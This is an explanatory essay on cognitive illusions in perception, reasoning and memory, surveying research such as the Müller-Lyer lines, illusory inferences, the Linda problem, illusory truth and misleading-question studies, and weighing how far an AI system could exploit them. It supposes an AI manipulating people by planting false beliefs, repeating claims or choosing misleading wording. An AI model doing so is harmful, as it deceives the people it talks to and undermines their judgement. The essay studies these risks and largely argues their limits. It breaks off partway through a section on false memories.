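# Cognitive illusions and the manipulation of human beliefs and actions by AI

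## Perceptual illusions and the ways people can be influenced

An illusion is a systematic error that most people make under the same conditions and that tends to persist after someone explains it. The familiar examples are visual, such as two equal lines that look unequal or two patches of the same grey that look different. Psychologists have found similar errors in reasoning, where most people give the same wrong answer to certain problems, and in memory, where people recall events that never happened. Illusions in judgement, reasoning or memory, rather than in sight or hearing, are called cognitive illusions.

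Artificial intelligence (AI) gives the subject a practical side. An AI system can talk to many people at once, vary what it tells each of them, and record what worked. Such a system might be able to distort belief, memory and action much as a drawing can deceive the eye. It might use errors that psychologists have already catalogued, or find some that nobody has described yet. The history of visual illusions gives the second possibility a little support, since one of the best known was not published until 1889, although people were presumably susceptible to it before then.

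Vision is a good place to start because we can use a ruler or a light meter to check whether a viewer is mistaken. Checking beliefs and memories is often much harder.

### The checker shadow and the Müller-Lyer lines

Adelson (1995) drew a chequered floor with a shadow across part of it and marked two squares, A in the light and B in the shadow. A looks dark and B looks pale, but they are the same shade of grey, as anyone can see by covering the rest of the picture.

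The amount of light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both the paint and the lighting, and the eye receives only their product. A white surface in shadow may send back less light than a black one in full sun. To judge the paint, a viewer has to allow for the lighting, and the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, which hosts the picture, lists the cues that people use. Square B is paler than its neighbours, which is usually a sign of pale material. The shadow has a soft edge, whereas painted boundaries tend to be sharp. Where four checks meet, their edges form an X, which usually indicates a change of paint rather than light. Together these cues suggest a pale check in shadow, so B looks pale. The same allowance for lighting keeps a grey surface looking grey when it passes from sun to shade, an ability that Adelson, in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, calls lightness constancy.

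Whether this is an error depends on what the viewer is asked to judge. The viewer is right about which square has the paler paint in the scene but wrong about how much ink is on the page. The Perceptual Science Group judges the effect by the scene and counts it as a success of the visual system, which measures light poorly because that is not its function. Nobody can call a judgement mistaken without saying what it should have been. The same applies to a cognitive bias, which is any systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm. A bias need not be an illusion, because it can go away once it is pointed out, as when a shopper stops reading 4.99 as "about four" after a friend mentions it.

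The other standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. Two lines are the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads, which fold back over the line. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) reviews the explanations researchers have offered since: viewers average over the whole figure, misplace the ends of the lines, move their eyes too far, or read the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings. Several of these have some evidence behind them, but none accounts for everything, and more than one mechanism may be at work. This is relevant to undiscovered weaknesses because people have been producing the effect on demand for well over a century without agreeing on why it happens.

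For decades many psychologists thought that most people do not share the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the figure to people in more than a dozen societies and reported that American students saw a large effect, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa saw almost none. The proposed explanation was that people who grow up around square-cornered buildings learn to see the figure's fins as signs of depth. Amir and Firestone think this explanation is almost certainly false, because the illusion also appears in non-human animals, in figures with curved lines or no lines at all, in senses other than sight, and in people born blind whose sight doctors later restored.

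The older field data also conflict with the carpentry explanation. In work published in 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers gave Murray Islanders a box with a sliding lid and asked them to make the two lines equal. All of them showed the illusion, though less strongly than English adults. A few years later he found that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, showed it more strongly than the English did. The findings from animals and from people with restored sight are strong evidence that culture doesn't create the illusion. Culture may still change its size, and Rivers's measurements do differ from group to group, though he worried that translation and differing approaches to the task might explain some of that.

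### Knowing the truth does not remove the effect

A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. This is the most important feature of illusions for understanding influence, because explanation is the usual way to correct a mistake, but it does not make the illusion disappear.

In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1985) built a theory of the mind partly on the persistence of perceptual illusions. He considered reflexes stupid in two ways. They involve no inference, since the stimulus triggers the response directly, and they are "encapsulated", meaning that what a person believes or wants doesn't affect them. In his example, you will blink if an old friend jabs a finger close enough to your eye and fast enough, even if you are certain he would never poke you. Fodor argued that perception is clever in that it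 infers a great deal from thin evidence, but that it is encapsulated in the same way as reflexes. Knowing that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are the same length doesn't make the illusion go away, and neither does wanting it to. Fodor thought this made sense for an animal that needs to see what is there rather than what it hopes is there.

Philosophers now distinguish cognitive impenetrability from informational encapsulation. A process is cognitively impenetrable if the person's beliefs and desires cannot directly influence it. It is informationally encapsulated if it cannot draw on any information stored outside itself, which is a stronger condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates the difference with the McGurk effect, in which people watch a face saying "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and hear "da". This shows that vision can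 affect speech perception, but it does not by itself show that beliefs can.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with Fodor's view. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a noise replaced the first sound of a word, leaving only "–eel". When the sentence ended with "axle" they heard "wheel", and when it ended with "orange" they heard "peel". The meaning of the sentence seems to have changed what they heard. In another experiment, people saw a single flash together with two beeps and reported two flashes, and no single specialised system obviously handles both flashes and beeps. Together, these findings make it hard to maintain that perception is sealed off from everything else. Fodor's argument from illusions doesn't require that, though. He concluded only that some of what a person knows doesn't affect how things look, and the ruler test supports that quite well.

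Fodor also held that thinking, unlike seeing, is not encapsulated: it is slow, largely under voluntary control, and can draw on anything the person knows. If he was right, people can use their knowledge to correct a false belief even when it cannot correct what they see. Someone who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal but no longer believes it, and will act on the measurement. On this view, an AI could plant a false belief only by overcoming everything the person knows, and could not rely on a narrow process that ignores most of it. Whether explanation corrects errors of inference this easily has to be tested by experiment.

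### Seeing as inference

Perceptual errors are systematic because what reaches the eye is ambiguous. When a long straight edge slides past a small hole, a viewer can detect only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, so an edge moving sideways and the same edge moving downwards can look identical. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem, and it constantly affects the brain's local measurements of motion. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that what we see is a best guess that combines the evidence of the senses with past experience.

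Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned this suggestion into a calculation. They made two assumptions. Measurements of motion contain random error, or noise. And slow movement is more common than fast movement, with no movement at all the likeliest case. The second assumption is a prior, which is what a perceiver or reasoner takes to be likely before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule then says how to combine the prior with the measurement. If both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve and the prior centres on zero speed, the result for motion along a line is:

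estimate = measurement × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance is a measure of spread (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose an object moves at a speed of 10, the measurement is also 10, and the prior is centred on zero with a variance of 4. If the noise variance is 1, the estimate is 10 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 8. If the noise variance is 4, the estimate is 10 × 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 5. The noisier the measurement, the more the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

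This formula is the simplest case of the matrix equation that Weiss and colleagues used for motion in two dimensions. In their model, the noise variance depends on contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of the image, and halving the contrast quadruples the variance. The model therefore predicts the drop from 8 to 5 when the same object moves at the same speed at half the contrast. People do judge low-contrast patterns to be slower, which may be part of why drivers tend to speed up in fog. A blurred object should also seem slower, because blur weakens the differences in brightness needed to measure motion, but the experiments that Weiss and colleagues set out to explain varied contrast, not blur.

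A harder test of the model used a thin rhombus moving horizontally. People see it move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. Earlier theories needed a different rule for each situation. In the model, the edges of a thin rhombus provide little information about its overall motion because they all run in nearly the same direction. At low contrast, the prior therefore outweighs that information and shifts the estimate to a slower, diagonal velocity. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of low-contrast shapes from thin to fat, and the model closely matched their answers with one adjustable parameter. No value of that parameter would have led the model to predict greater accuracy for thin shapes than for fat ones, so that result would have counted against it.

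In the same issue of the journal, Geisler and Kersten concluded that such illusions may be just what a rational perceptual system would produce. The arithmetic above illustrates this. If speeds follow the prior and the noise variance is 4, the raw measurement has an average squared error of 4, and the estimate, which also uses the prior, has half that. But at a speed of 10, which is five standard deviations from zero and would hardly ever occur, the estimate's average squared error is 26, while the raw measurement's is still 4. A system can therefore be the best available on average and still be badly wrong about particular inputs. Natural inputs roughly follow the prior, but a person or machine designing a trick can deliberately choose the inputs that cause large errors.

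Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for their prior and chose it because it seemed reasonable and worked. They also set the model's adjustable number by hand for each experiment. The simple version of the model is slightly wrong about one of its central cases. The apparent slowing of a faint pattern depends mainly on the ratio between its contrast and that of the pattern beside it, and hardly at all on their overall contrast, but the model predicts that overall contrast should matter. A later version fixes this by adding a step that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast. The basic model does not cover rotation, expansion or scenes with several moving objects, and it does not address the Müller-Lyer illusion.

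More generally, a theorist who chooses the prior after seeing the illusion can make almost any mistake look rational. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues proposed measuring how fast things actually move in the world, and checking whether the people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns also misjudge direction the most, as they should if a single parameter produces both errors.

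### The limits of a visual trick

Visual illusions depend on the display. In the checker shadow illusion, the two greys look the same once the shadow and surrounding squares are removed. The distortion is also limited in size, so a large enough real difference usually overcomes it. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) told people to go by first impressions and choose the longer line or larger shape, while the illusion biased them towards the wrong one. People got better at all four illusions in the study as the real difference grew. When one Müller-Lyer line was 28 or 36 per cent longer than the other, even the non-experts chose correctly 87 per cent of the time.

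The study compared 44 experts, who interpreted medical scans for a living or were training to, with 107 students. The experts did better on three of the illusions, although on the Müller-Lyer lines their advantage appeared only when the real difference was large. Long practice may therefore weaken an illusion that persists after a simple explanation. But the experts may also have done better because people who see unusually well are drawn to the job. Among the experts, neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed each day predicted accuracy, which slightly weakens the case that practice made the difference.

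Measurement is the last safeguard against an illusion, but it works only when someone has a reason to measure. *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, a review of perceptual errors in medical imaging, notes that an illusion in a scan can mimic a lesion and send a healthy patient for further tests or an invasive procedure. A radiologist misled in this way doesn't sense that anything is wrong. Neither would someone with a false belief, and they may have no easy way to check it. The limits of the classic illusion drawings don't apply to every possible image, and researchers have since used computer models to alter pictures in ways that mislead people.

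### Persuasion, manipulation and compelled behaviour

An illusion changes how something looks. Getting a person to believe or do something requires a further step, and there are different ways to do this.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice by giving them reasons or information they can weigh. For example, a doctor might persuade a patient to take a drug by showing her the results of a trial, though she could look at the same results and decline.

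Manipulation means changing a person's belief or choice by bypassing or exploiting their weighing of reasons. For example, an online shop might show a countdown that says an offer ends in five minutes, but restart it for every visitor. The customer does weigh reasons, but the seller has made up the deadline that decides her choice and relies on her having no time to check it. Real cases are often harder to classify. A salesman who says only true things, but selects them carefully, both gives the listener reasons and exploits the listener's ignorance.

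Compelled behaviour is an action or bodily response that a person cannot withhold even when trying to. Fodor's blink is a clear case. The shopper pressured by the countdown is not compelled, because she can close the page. If she buys, she has still made a choice, however badly the seller has treated her.

The Müller-Lyer illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, but it doesn't force anyone to believe that they are, let alone act on that belief. A viewer who knows about the illusion can simply say that the lines are equal. People who worry about AI and illusions sometimes confuse these effects on appearance, belief and action. Showing that an AI could make people act against their will would take more than finding a picture or sentence that irresistibly changes how things seem to them. The picture or sentence would also have to control what they do, even after they have had a chance to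 reconsider.

### Measuring how far people move

Any claim that something influences people is a comparison. If 40 per cent of those who read a message go on to donate, that figure does not show whether the message had an effect unless we also know how many would have donated without it. The baseline is how often an outcome occurs without the influence being tested. Researchers usually get it from a control group, which goes through the same procedure without that influence. Ideally, researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups do not differ in some other way that could produce the result. The comparison of radiologists with students did not use random assignment.

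The simplest way to report a difference is in percentage points. Wincza and colleagues also tested the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle among small circles looks bigger than an equal circle among large ones. Experts picked the larger circle correctly in 49 per cent of the misleading trials and non-experts in 29 per cent, a gap of 20 percentage points. In relative terms the experts did 69 per cent better, which sounds much more impressive. Relative figures need particular care when the baseline is small, since a rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent is a doubling but only one percentage point. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the illusion steered non-experts to the wrong circle rather than just leaving them unsure.

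Many outcomes are matters of degree, such as how strongly someone holds an opinion or how confident they are in a memory. To compare results across different scales, researchers use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). In the Ebbinghaus case, the gap of 0.20 divided by a spread of roughly 0.38 gives about 0.5. That spread probably mixes differences between people with differences between easy and hard trials, so this figure only illustrates the calculation. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

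A message can change a group's average behaviour without giving its sender much control over any particular person. Suppose a message raises the number of donors from 30 people in a hundred to 40, and puts nobody off. Thirty of the forty would have given anyway, sixty still give nothing, and the message changed the behaviour of ten, whom the sender may be unable to identify even afterwards. This would be an excellent result for a charity or a political campaign that writes to millions. For someone who needs a particular guard to open a door, the same effect would only raise the chance of success from 30 per cent to 40. The blink reflex, by contrast, can be triggered in nearly everyone, nearly every time, but triggering it is of almost no use to anybody.

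An AI that could keep trying, and change its approach after each refusal, might be more likely to persuade a given person than a single message would be. But the attempts are not independent. Someone who has refused five times is probably harder to persuade than the average person was at the start, and has had five chances to notice the manipulation.

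## Illusions of reasoning

People correct many errors of reasoning once someone points them out, as we would expect if Fodor was right that thinking can draw on anything a person knows. But psychologists have also found problems that most people get wrong in the same way and with full confidence, and some of these errors persist even after a warning that something is wrong.

### The ace that cannot be there

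Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true and the other is false:

- If there is a king, there is an ace.
- If there is no king, there is an ace.

In *Illusory inferences*, Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) gave 20 visitors to a puzzle website a problem asking whether there is an ace. Fifteen said yes, and the other five said there might or might not be. Nobody gave the correct answer, that there cannot be an ace.

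The proof needs one fact about "if". The statement "if there is a king, there is an ace" is false in just one case, where there is a king and no ace. That leaves four kinds of hand to check:

| Hand | "If king, ace" | "If no king, ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | True | True | No |
| King, no ace | False | True | Yes |
| Ace, no king | True | True | No |
| Neither | True | False | Yes |

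Only two hands fit the puzzle, and neither contains an ace. One of the statements has to be false, and if either is false, there is no ace.

In a laboratory version, Johnson-Laird and Savary joined the two statements with "or else" and added that the hand contained a king. All 16 Princeton students who took part concluded that there was an ace. Their confidence in their wrong answers averaged 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.3 on two control problems of similar length, which they nearly always got right.

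Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2024), in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, gave Spanish undergraduates the puzzle with three answers to choose from. In one experiment, 69 per cent chose the ace and 8 per cent chose the right answer. In another, 56 per cent chose the ace and 10 per cent chose the right answer. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The puzzle therefore leads people to a particular wrong answer, as the Ebbinghaus circles do, instead of just confusing them.

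### How a computer program found the illusion

Johnson-Laird and Savary argue that people make this mistake because, to spare their working memory, they picture only the situations in which a statement is true. For the first statement, they picture a hand with a king and an ace, and for the second, a hand with an ace and no king. Both hands have an ace, so the answer seems obvious. But the solution depends on the fact that one statement is false whenever the other is true, which neither picture includes. On most problems this omission doesn't lead to errors, because picturing what is true is enough to reach a valid conclusion.

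Johnson-Laird discovered this illusion by accident. He had written a program that reasoned the way his theory says people do, and while debugging it he gave it a similar problem. The program concluded that there was an ace when it used the abbreviated pictures, but rejected that conclusion when it used complete ones. He assumed this was a bug and searched for it without success, then worked the problem out by hand and found that the rejection was correct.

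He and Savary then had the program search a vast set of inferences for other cases in which the two methods disagreed. Such cases were rare, but the ones they tested on people misled most of them. This is a modest precedent for using machines to find undiscovered weaknesses in human reasoning, because a model of human thinking revealed an error that no researcher had described. The search covered only simple logical sentences, though, and relied on a theory of reasoning that psychologists had already worked out.

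### Whether people just read "if" differently

Some psychologists deny that the card puzzle reveals any error. They hold the suppositional theory, under which an "if" statement doesn't apply when its first part is false. If a hand has a king and an ace, the first statement is true and the second doesn't apply because there is a king, so exactly one statement is true, as the puzzle requires. A hand with an ace and no king passes in the same way. A hand without an ace fails because one statement is false and the other doesn't apply. On this reading, the majority is right that there must be an ace.

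This is a good objection, since it yields the answer that most people give, and people often do use "if" that way in everyday language. But it fits the instructions less well, because they say that the other statement is false, which is different from not applying.

A better test is to remove the word "if". Johnson-Laird and Savary describe an experiment in which one of these statements about a hand of cards is true and the other is false: "there is a king or an ace, or both" and "there is a queen and an ace". When asked whether the hand could contain a queen and an ace, nearly everyone said yes, but that would make both statements true. Nearly everyone also said that it could contain a king and an ace, which is correct. Both questions relied on the same statements, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain why people went wrong on only one of them.

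Johnson-Laird and Savary also gave 40 students three illusory problems built from "or", and between 63 and 85 per cent drew the predicted wrong conclusion. 98 per cent answered a matching control problem correctly. This is slightly weaker evidence than the queen and ace problem, because each problem's premises contradict each other. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the students' mistake was to overlook the contradiction.

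Wording still affects people's answers. When Espino and colleagues replaced "if" with the logically equivalent "only if", the share answering "ace" fell from 69 to 31 per cent. Most people now said there might or might not be an ace, which is also wrong, and only 5 per cent were right. Johnson-Laird's theory predicted that switch, but not the result with "if and only if", where people split almost evenly between the two answers.

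The assumptions people make in conversation also contribute to illusions of reasoning. Suppose you hear that "John speaks English and Mary speaks French, or Bill speaks German", and then that John speaks English. About 85 per cent of people conclude that Mary speaks French. This does not follow, because the first sentence would also be true if Bill spoke German and Mary did not speak French. But a listener may reasonably assume that the speaker mentioned John to settle which half of the sentence was true, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that the inference can be justifiable on such assumptions.

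To remove conversation from the problem, Chung, Bade and colleagues (2022), in *Question-answer dynamics in deductive fallacies without language*, presented it as silent animations of water running through pipes with hidden gates. The corresponding error was made by 42 per cent of people with one layout of pipes and 19 per cent with another. Errors were less common when the animation left out the misleading clue. Language seems to account for a large part of the effect, but not all of it. The figures don't give its exact share, because the people and materials differed from those in the spoken version.

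### Linda the bank teller

The best-known error in judging probability is the conjunction error, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1983 with a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well Linda resembles each description, and that adding "feminist" improves the resemblance.

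The wording may partly explain this error too. Chung and colleagues point out that a reader who sees the two options side by side may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent that reading by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell to 57 per cent of 75 people.

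*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes another explanation of the error, in which people follow probability theory but their estimates contain random noise. If the two true probabilities are close, noise will often push the estimate for the combination above the estimate for the single event. On average this can happen at most half the time, because the combination is never truly more probable than the single event. The original 85 per cent is far above that limit, so noise alone cannot explain it. Noise might explain much of the error that remains once the wording is clear, because a true rate of 50 per cent could easily produce the observed 57 per cent in a sample of 75.

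### Moses and the ark

"How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", although it was Noah who built the ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson, who published the effect in 1981, told participants that some questions might contain a mistake and asked them to point out any they found. Even so, 81 per cent of those who knew the story answered without pointing out the mistake. Almost everybody notices if the name is Nixon instead. The false name has to nearly fit the story, which suggests that readers check roughly whether a sentence matches what they know and do not compare every word.

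The Moses question shows that people can know a fact and still fail to use it. The false claim is in a part of the sentence they aren't asked about, so answering the question means passing over it. Expertise gives some protection. Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false assumptions, such as one asking which US state the forty-niners went to in search of oil (they were after gold). The students caught more errors in their own subject than in the other, but they still missed some in their own, including errors that the experimenters had underlined and set in bold.

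### Repetition and perceived truth

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7, while the ratings of new statements hardly changed. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

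A shift of half a point is small for one person and one claim, but Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found it even for statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants who later showed that they knew the word "kilt" had still rated the sentence as truer after seeing it twice.

In experiments by Madeline Jalbert, Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz (2020), telling people in advance that half of the statements would be false reduced the illusory truth effect but did not remove it. Asking people to judge accuracy from the start seems to work better. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that people who rated each claim's truth when they first saw it were no more likely to believe it when it was repeated, provided they knew the right answer. This does little good for claims outside the reader's knowledge, which are presumably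 the ones a deceiver would repeat.

### The dispute over better questions

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that psychologists make people look more irrational than they are. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he objected both to the standard used to judge people's answers and to the format of the questions. If probability describes how often something happens in a long series, as one respectable view holds, it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. He said that most of the errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead. Klaus Fiedler had already asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only about 22 per cent of respondents said there were more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

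Suppose 1 per cent of women in some group have breast cancer, a scan detects 80 per cent of cancers, and 9.6 per cent of healthy women also test positive. Many people, including doctors, guess that the chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is near 80 per cent. Gigerenzer would restate the problem in what he calls natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive too. So 8 of the 103 women with positive scans, or about 8 per cent, have cancer.

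When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested such problems in 1995, people solved 16 per cent correctly with percentages and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. In a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017), natural frequencies raised the average from 4 to 24 per cent, which still left about three-quarters of answers wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They pointed out that they had already reported that people make fewer errors with frequencies. In their 1983 paper, 65 per cent of people made the conjunction error when estimating what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and 25 per cent did when estimating how many out of 100. They argued that the error was still real. In their view, the frequency question helps by encouraging people to think of one group as part of another, which works only if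 they see both groups. When each person estimated just one of the numbers for women like Linda, those asked about feminist bank tellers again gave higher figures than those asked about bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky also argued that people talk about the probability of single events every day, and that it is fair to expect their answers to be consistent.

Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig (an ally of Gigerenzer's) and Kahneman ran a joint study in 2001 to resolve the dispute. They found that the conjunction error still occurred in some frequency versions of the problem but disappeared in others, and the two sides continued to disagree about why.

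Gigerenzer showed that people reason much better when someone presents a problem clearly. But if an error depends on wording, whoever chooses the words can also exploit it. A doctor who wants a patient to understand her scan can use natural frequencies, while someone who wants to mislead her can quote only the 80 per cent figure.

### What warnings and training can fix

A general warning does little to prevent the card illusion. Bonnie Meyer, a colleague of Johnson-Laird and Savary, asked people to think aloud and warned some of them that the problems were tricky and that they might feel sure of a wrong answer. Those who were warned slowed down but kept making the mistake. One of them went over the premises several times, suspected that the answer was too easy, and then said, "something is wrong somewhere – I don't know what it is."

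Telling people what to check works far better. In *Illusions in modal reasoning*, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird reduced the errors by asking people to check their conclusions against the rule that only one premise was true. *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* (2000) reports what it calls the first effective antidote, for puzzles that use words such as "some" and "none". The experimenters taught people to check each conclusion twice, first supposing that the first statement was true and the second false, then the reverse. They then did as well on the illusions as on the control problems.

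Explanation also works, at least for the problem at hand. Everyone to whom Johnson-Laird and Savary explained the error in person eventually understood it. But the wrong answer remains appealing, and the two psychologists had to keep checking the program's output to convince themselves it was wrong. As with the Müller-Lyer lines, a person who knows the answer is false can reject it, but it still looks right. This supports Fodor's view of thinking, with the qualification that the knowledge has to be specific, since a vague sense that something was wrong was not enough.

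Broader training has had some success. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game or watch a video about several common biases, including the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The game reduced bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months later, while the video reduced them by about 19 per cent both times. These are useful gains from a single session, but most of the bias remained. Participants also knew they were in a study about judgement, whereas the target of a deception has no such cue.

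### What an exploiter would gain

Espino and colleagues imagine a robber who knows logic and knows that the cameras are recording. He tells a cashier that only one of these two statements is true: if she conceals the combination to the safe, he will kill her; and if she doesn't conceal it, he will kill her. Everyone in the bank hears a threat. Taken literally, his words imply that he will not kill her, by the same proof as for the ace. A speaker can thus use an illusory inference to give a listener a false belief without stating it.

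An exploiter of these illusions might predict which sentences would mislead people. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* (2022) reports that one group's ratings of how strongly one event depends on another predicted almost perfectly how often a separate group drew the fallacious conclusion. The exploiter would not need to know much about a particular target, since most people make these errors.

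But each trick produces a wrong conclusion on only one question, and only if a suitable illusion exists for that question. Johnson-Laird and Savary's program found few such illusions. The target also has to work the problem out in her head. Young (2024), in *science of mental models*, quotes Johnson-Laird on an experiment in which people solved reasoning problems either unaided or by listing every possibility with pencil and paper. Listing the possibilities raised accuracy from about two-thirds to 95 per cent and cut the time per problem from 24 seconds to 15.

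Consulting other people can protect someone from an illusion of reasoning. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) gave the Linda problem to people working alone and in groups of three. Without payment for a correct answer, 58 per cent of the individuals and 26 per cent of the groups made the conjunction error. With payment, the figures were 33 and 10 per cent. Discussion helps with a problem like this because a person who sees the answer can prove it to the others. It would help much less with a claim that everyone in the group has heard repeated and none of them can check.

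## False memories and how they are induced

A false memory is an experience of remembering something that did not happen, or did not happen in that way. It differs from a false belief about the past, which a person can hold without remembering anything. For example, a woman may wrongly believe that she had chickenpox at three because her mother says so. Unlike an answer to the card puzzle, a false memory is usually hard to check because the event is over.

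### Reconstruction and source confusion

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story, sometimes months after reading it. Their versions became shorter and more ordinary. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Bartlett concluded in 1932 that people remember an event by rebuilding it from fragments and filling the gaps with what they know about how such things usually go, rather than by replaying a stored record. Expectations seem to contribute more to memory when the evidence is faint, as in vision.

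People also have to work out where a memory came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that memories carry no reliable label of their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. They take a memory with colours, sounds and a place as probably an experience, and one that is mostly the effort of thinking as probably an idea. This inference fails when people mistake a scene they have vividly imagined, or heard a sister describe many times, for one they saw.

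Source confusion is common even when nobody is trying to deceive. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people who had worked on ideas with and without an AI could later say which ideas had come from the AI. It estimated that they remembered the source of only 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest. For the longer elaborations of those ideas, the estimate was 62 per cent.

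### Word lists

A simple way to produce a false memory in the laboratory is to read someone a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, snooze, blanket". Every word relates to sleep, but "sleep" is not on the list. James Deese reported in 1959 that people often recall the missing word, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995.

In one of Roediger and McDermott's experiments, students heard 16 lists of 15 words. Each list had a theme word that was not on it. After half of the lists, the students wrote down all the words they could recall, and they included the theme word 55 per cent of the time. On a later recognition test, they said that 81 per cent of the theme words from those lists had been on them, compared with 79 per cent of the words that really had been. For lists they had not heard, they claimed to have heard the theme word 16 per cent of the time.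 They also said they specifically remembered hearing the absent words, rather than just assuming they had, about as often as they did for the real ones.

One explanation is that each word on the list brings "sleep" to mind, and the listener later confuses having thought of it with having heard it. Another is that people remember the gist of the list longer than its exact words. David Gallo and colleagues (1997) explained the effect to participants in advance and asked them to avoid it. The participants made fewer errors but still made many. The effect counts as a cognitive illusion because it persists even when people know about it.

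The effect is also narrow, because the experimenter can only induce a false memory of the word that the list already suggests. People who make many errors on word lists are at most slightly more likely to accept other kinds of false memory, so an 81 per cent rate for words does not imply a similar rate for events.

### Misleading questions

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that the wording of a question can change what a witness later reports. In 1974 she and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other, and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. In the "smashed" group, 32 per cent said yes, compared with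 14 per cent in the "hit" group and 12 per cent of those not asked about speed.

A question can also make people remember an object they never saw. In 1975 Loftus asked some students how fast a white sports car had been going "when it passed the barn", although the film they had watched contained no barn. A week later 17 per cent of them said they had seen one, compared with 3 per cent of students whose question did not mention it. People overlook the false detail in this question in the same way as they overlook Moses in the question about the ark.

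The effect can be much larger when the suggestion contradicts a detail that people saw only briefly. In 1978 Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a car at a road sign, then asked them a question that mentioned either the right sign or a wrong one. When the students later picked which of two slides they had seen, 75 per cent of those who had read about the right sign chose correctly. Only 41 per cent of those who had read about the wrong sign did, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

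Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) objected that these results could occur without any change in memory. Some of the misled students may never have noticed the sign, and others may have remembered it but assumed that the experimenter knew better. McCloskey and Zaragoza had people choose between the original item and a new one, leaving out the suggested item. The misled participants did about as well as everyone else, so the suggestion had evidently not erased their memory of the original item.

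That objection is strong evidence against erasure, but it does not rule out source confusion. Stephen Lindsay (1990) showed participants slides and then had them listen to an account containing false details. Before testing them, he told them that the account was wrong on the points he would ask about and that they should not report anything from it. Some who had heard the account soon after seeing the slides still reported its false details as things they had seen. They had no reason to defer to an account they knew was wrong, so they had probably confused the source. In most experiments, though, an unknown share of the "false memories" is deference to the account.

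### Lost in a shopping mall

*False memories in forensic psychology* points out that making people believe they saw a false detail is very different from making them believe they lived through an entire episode that never happened. In the 1990s, many psychologists suspected that some therapists had unintentionally implanted memories of entire episodes by helping clients to "recover" memories of childhood abuse. Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether this was possible, using a milder event.

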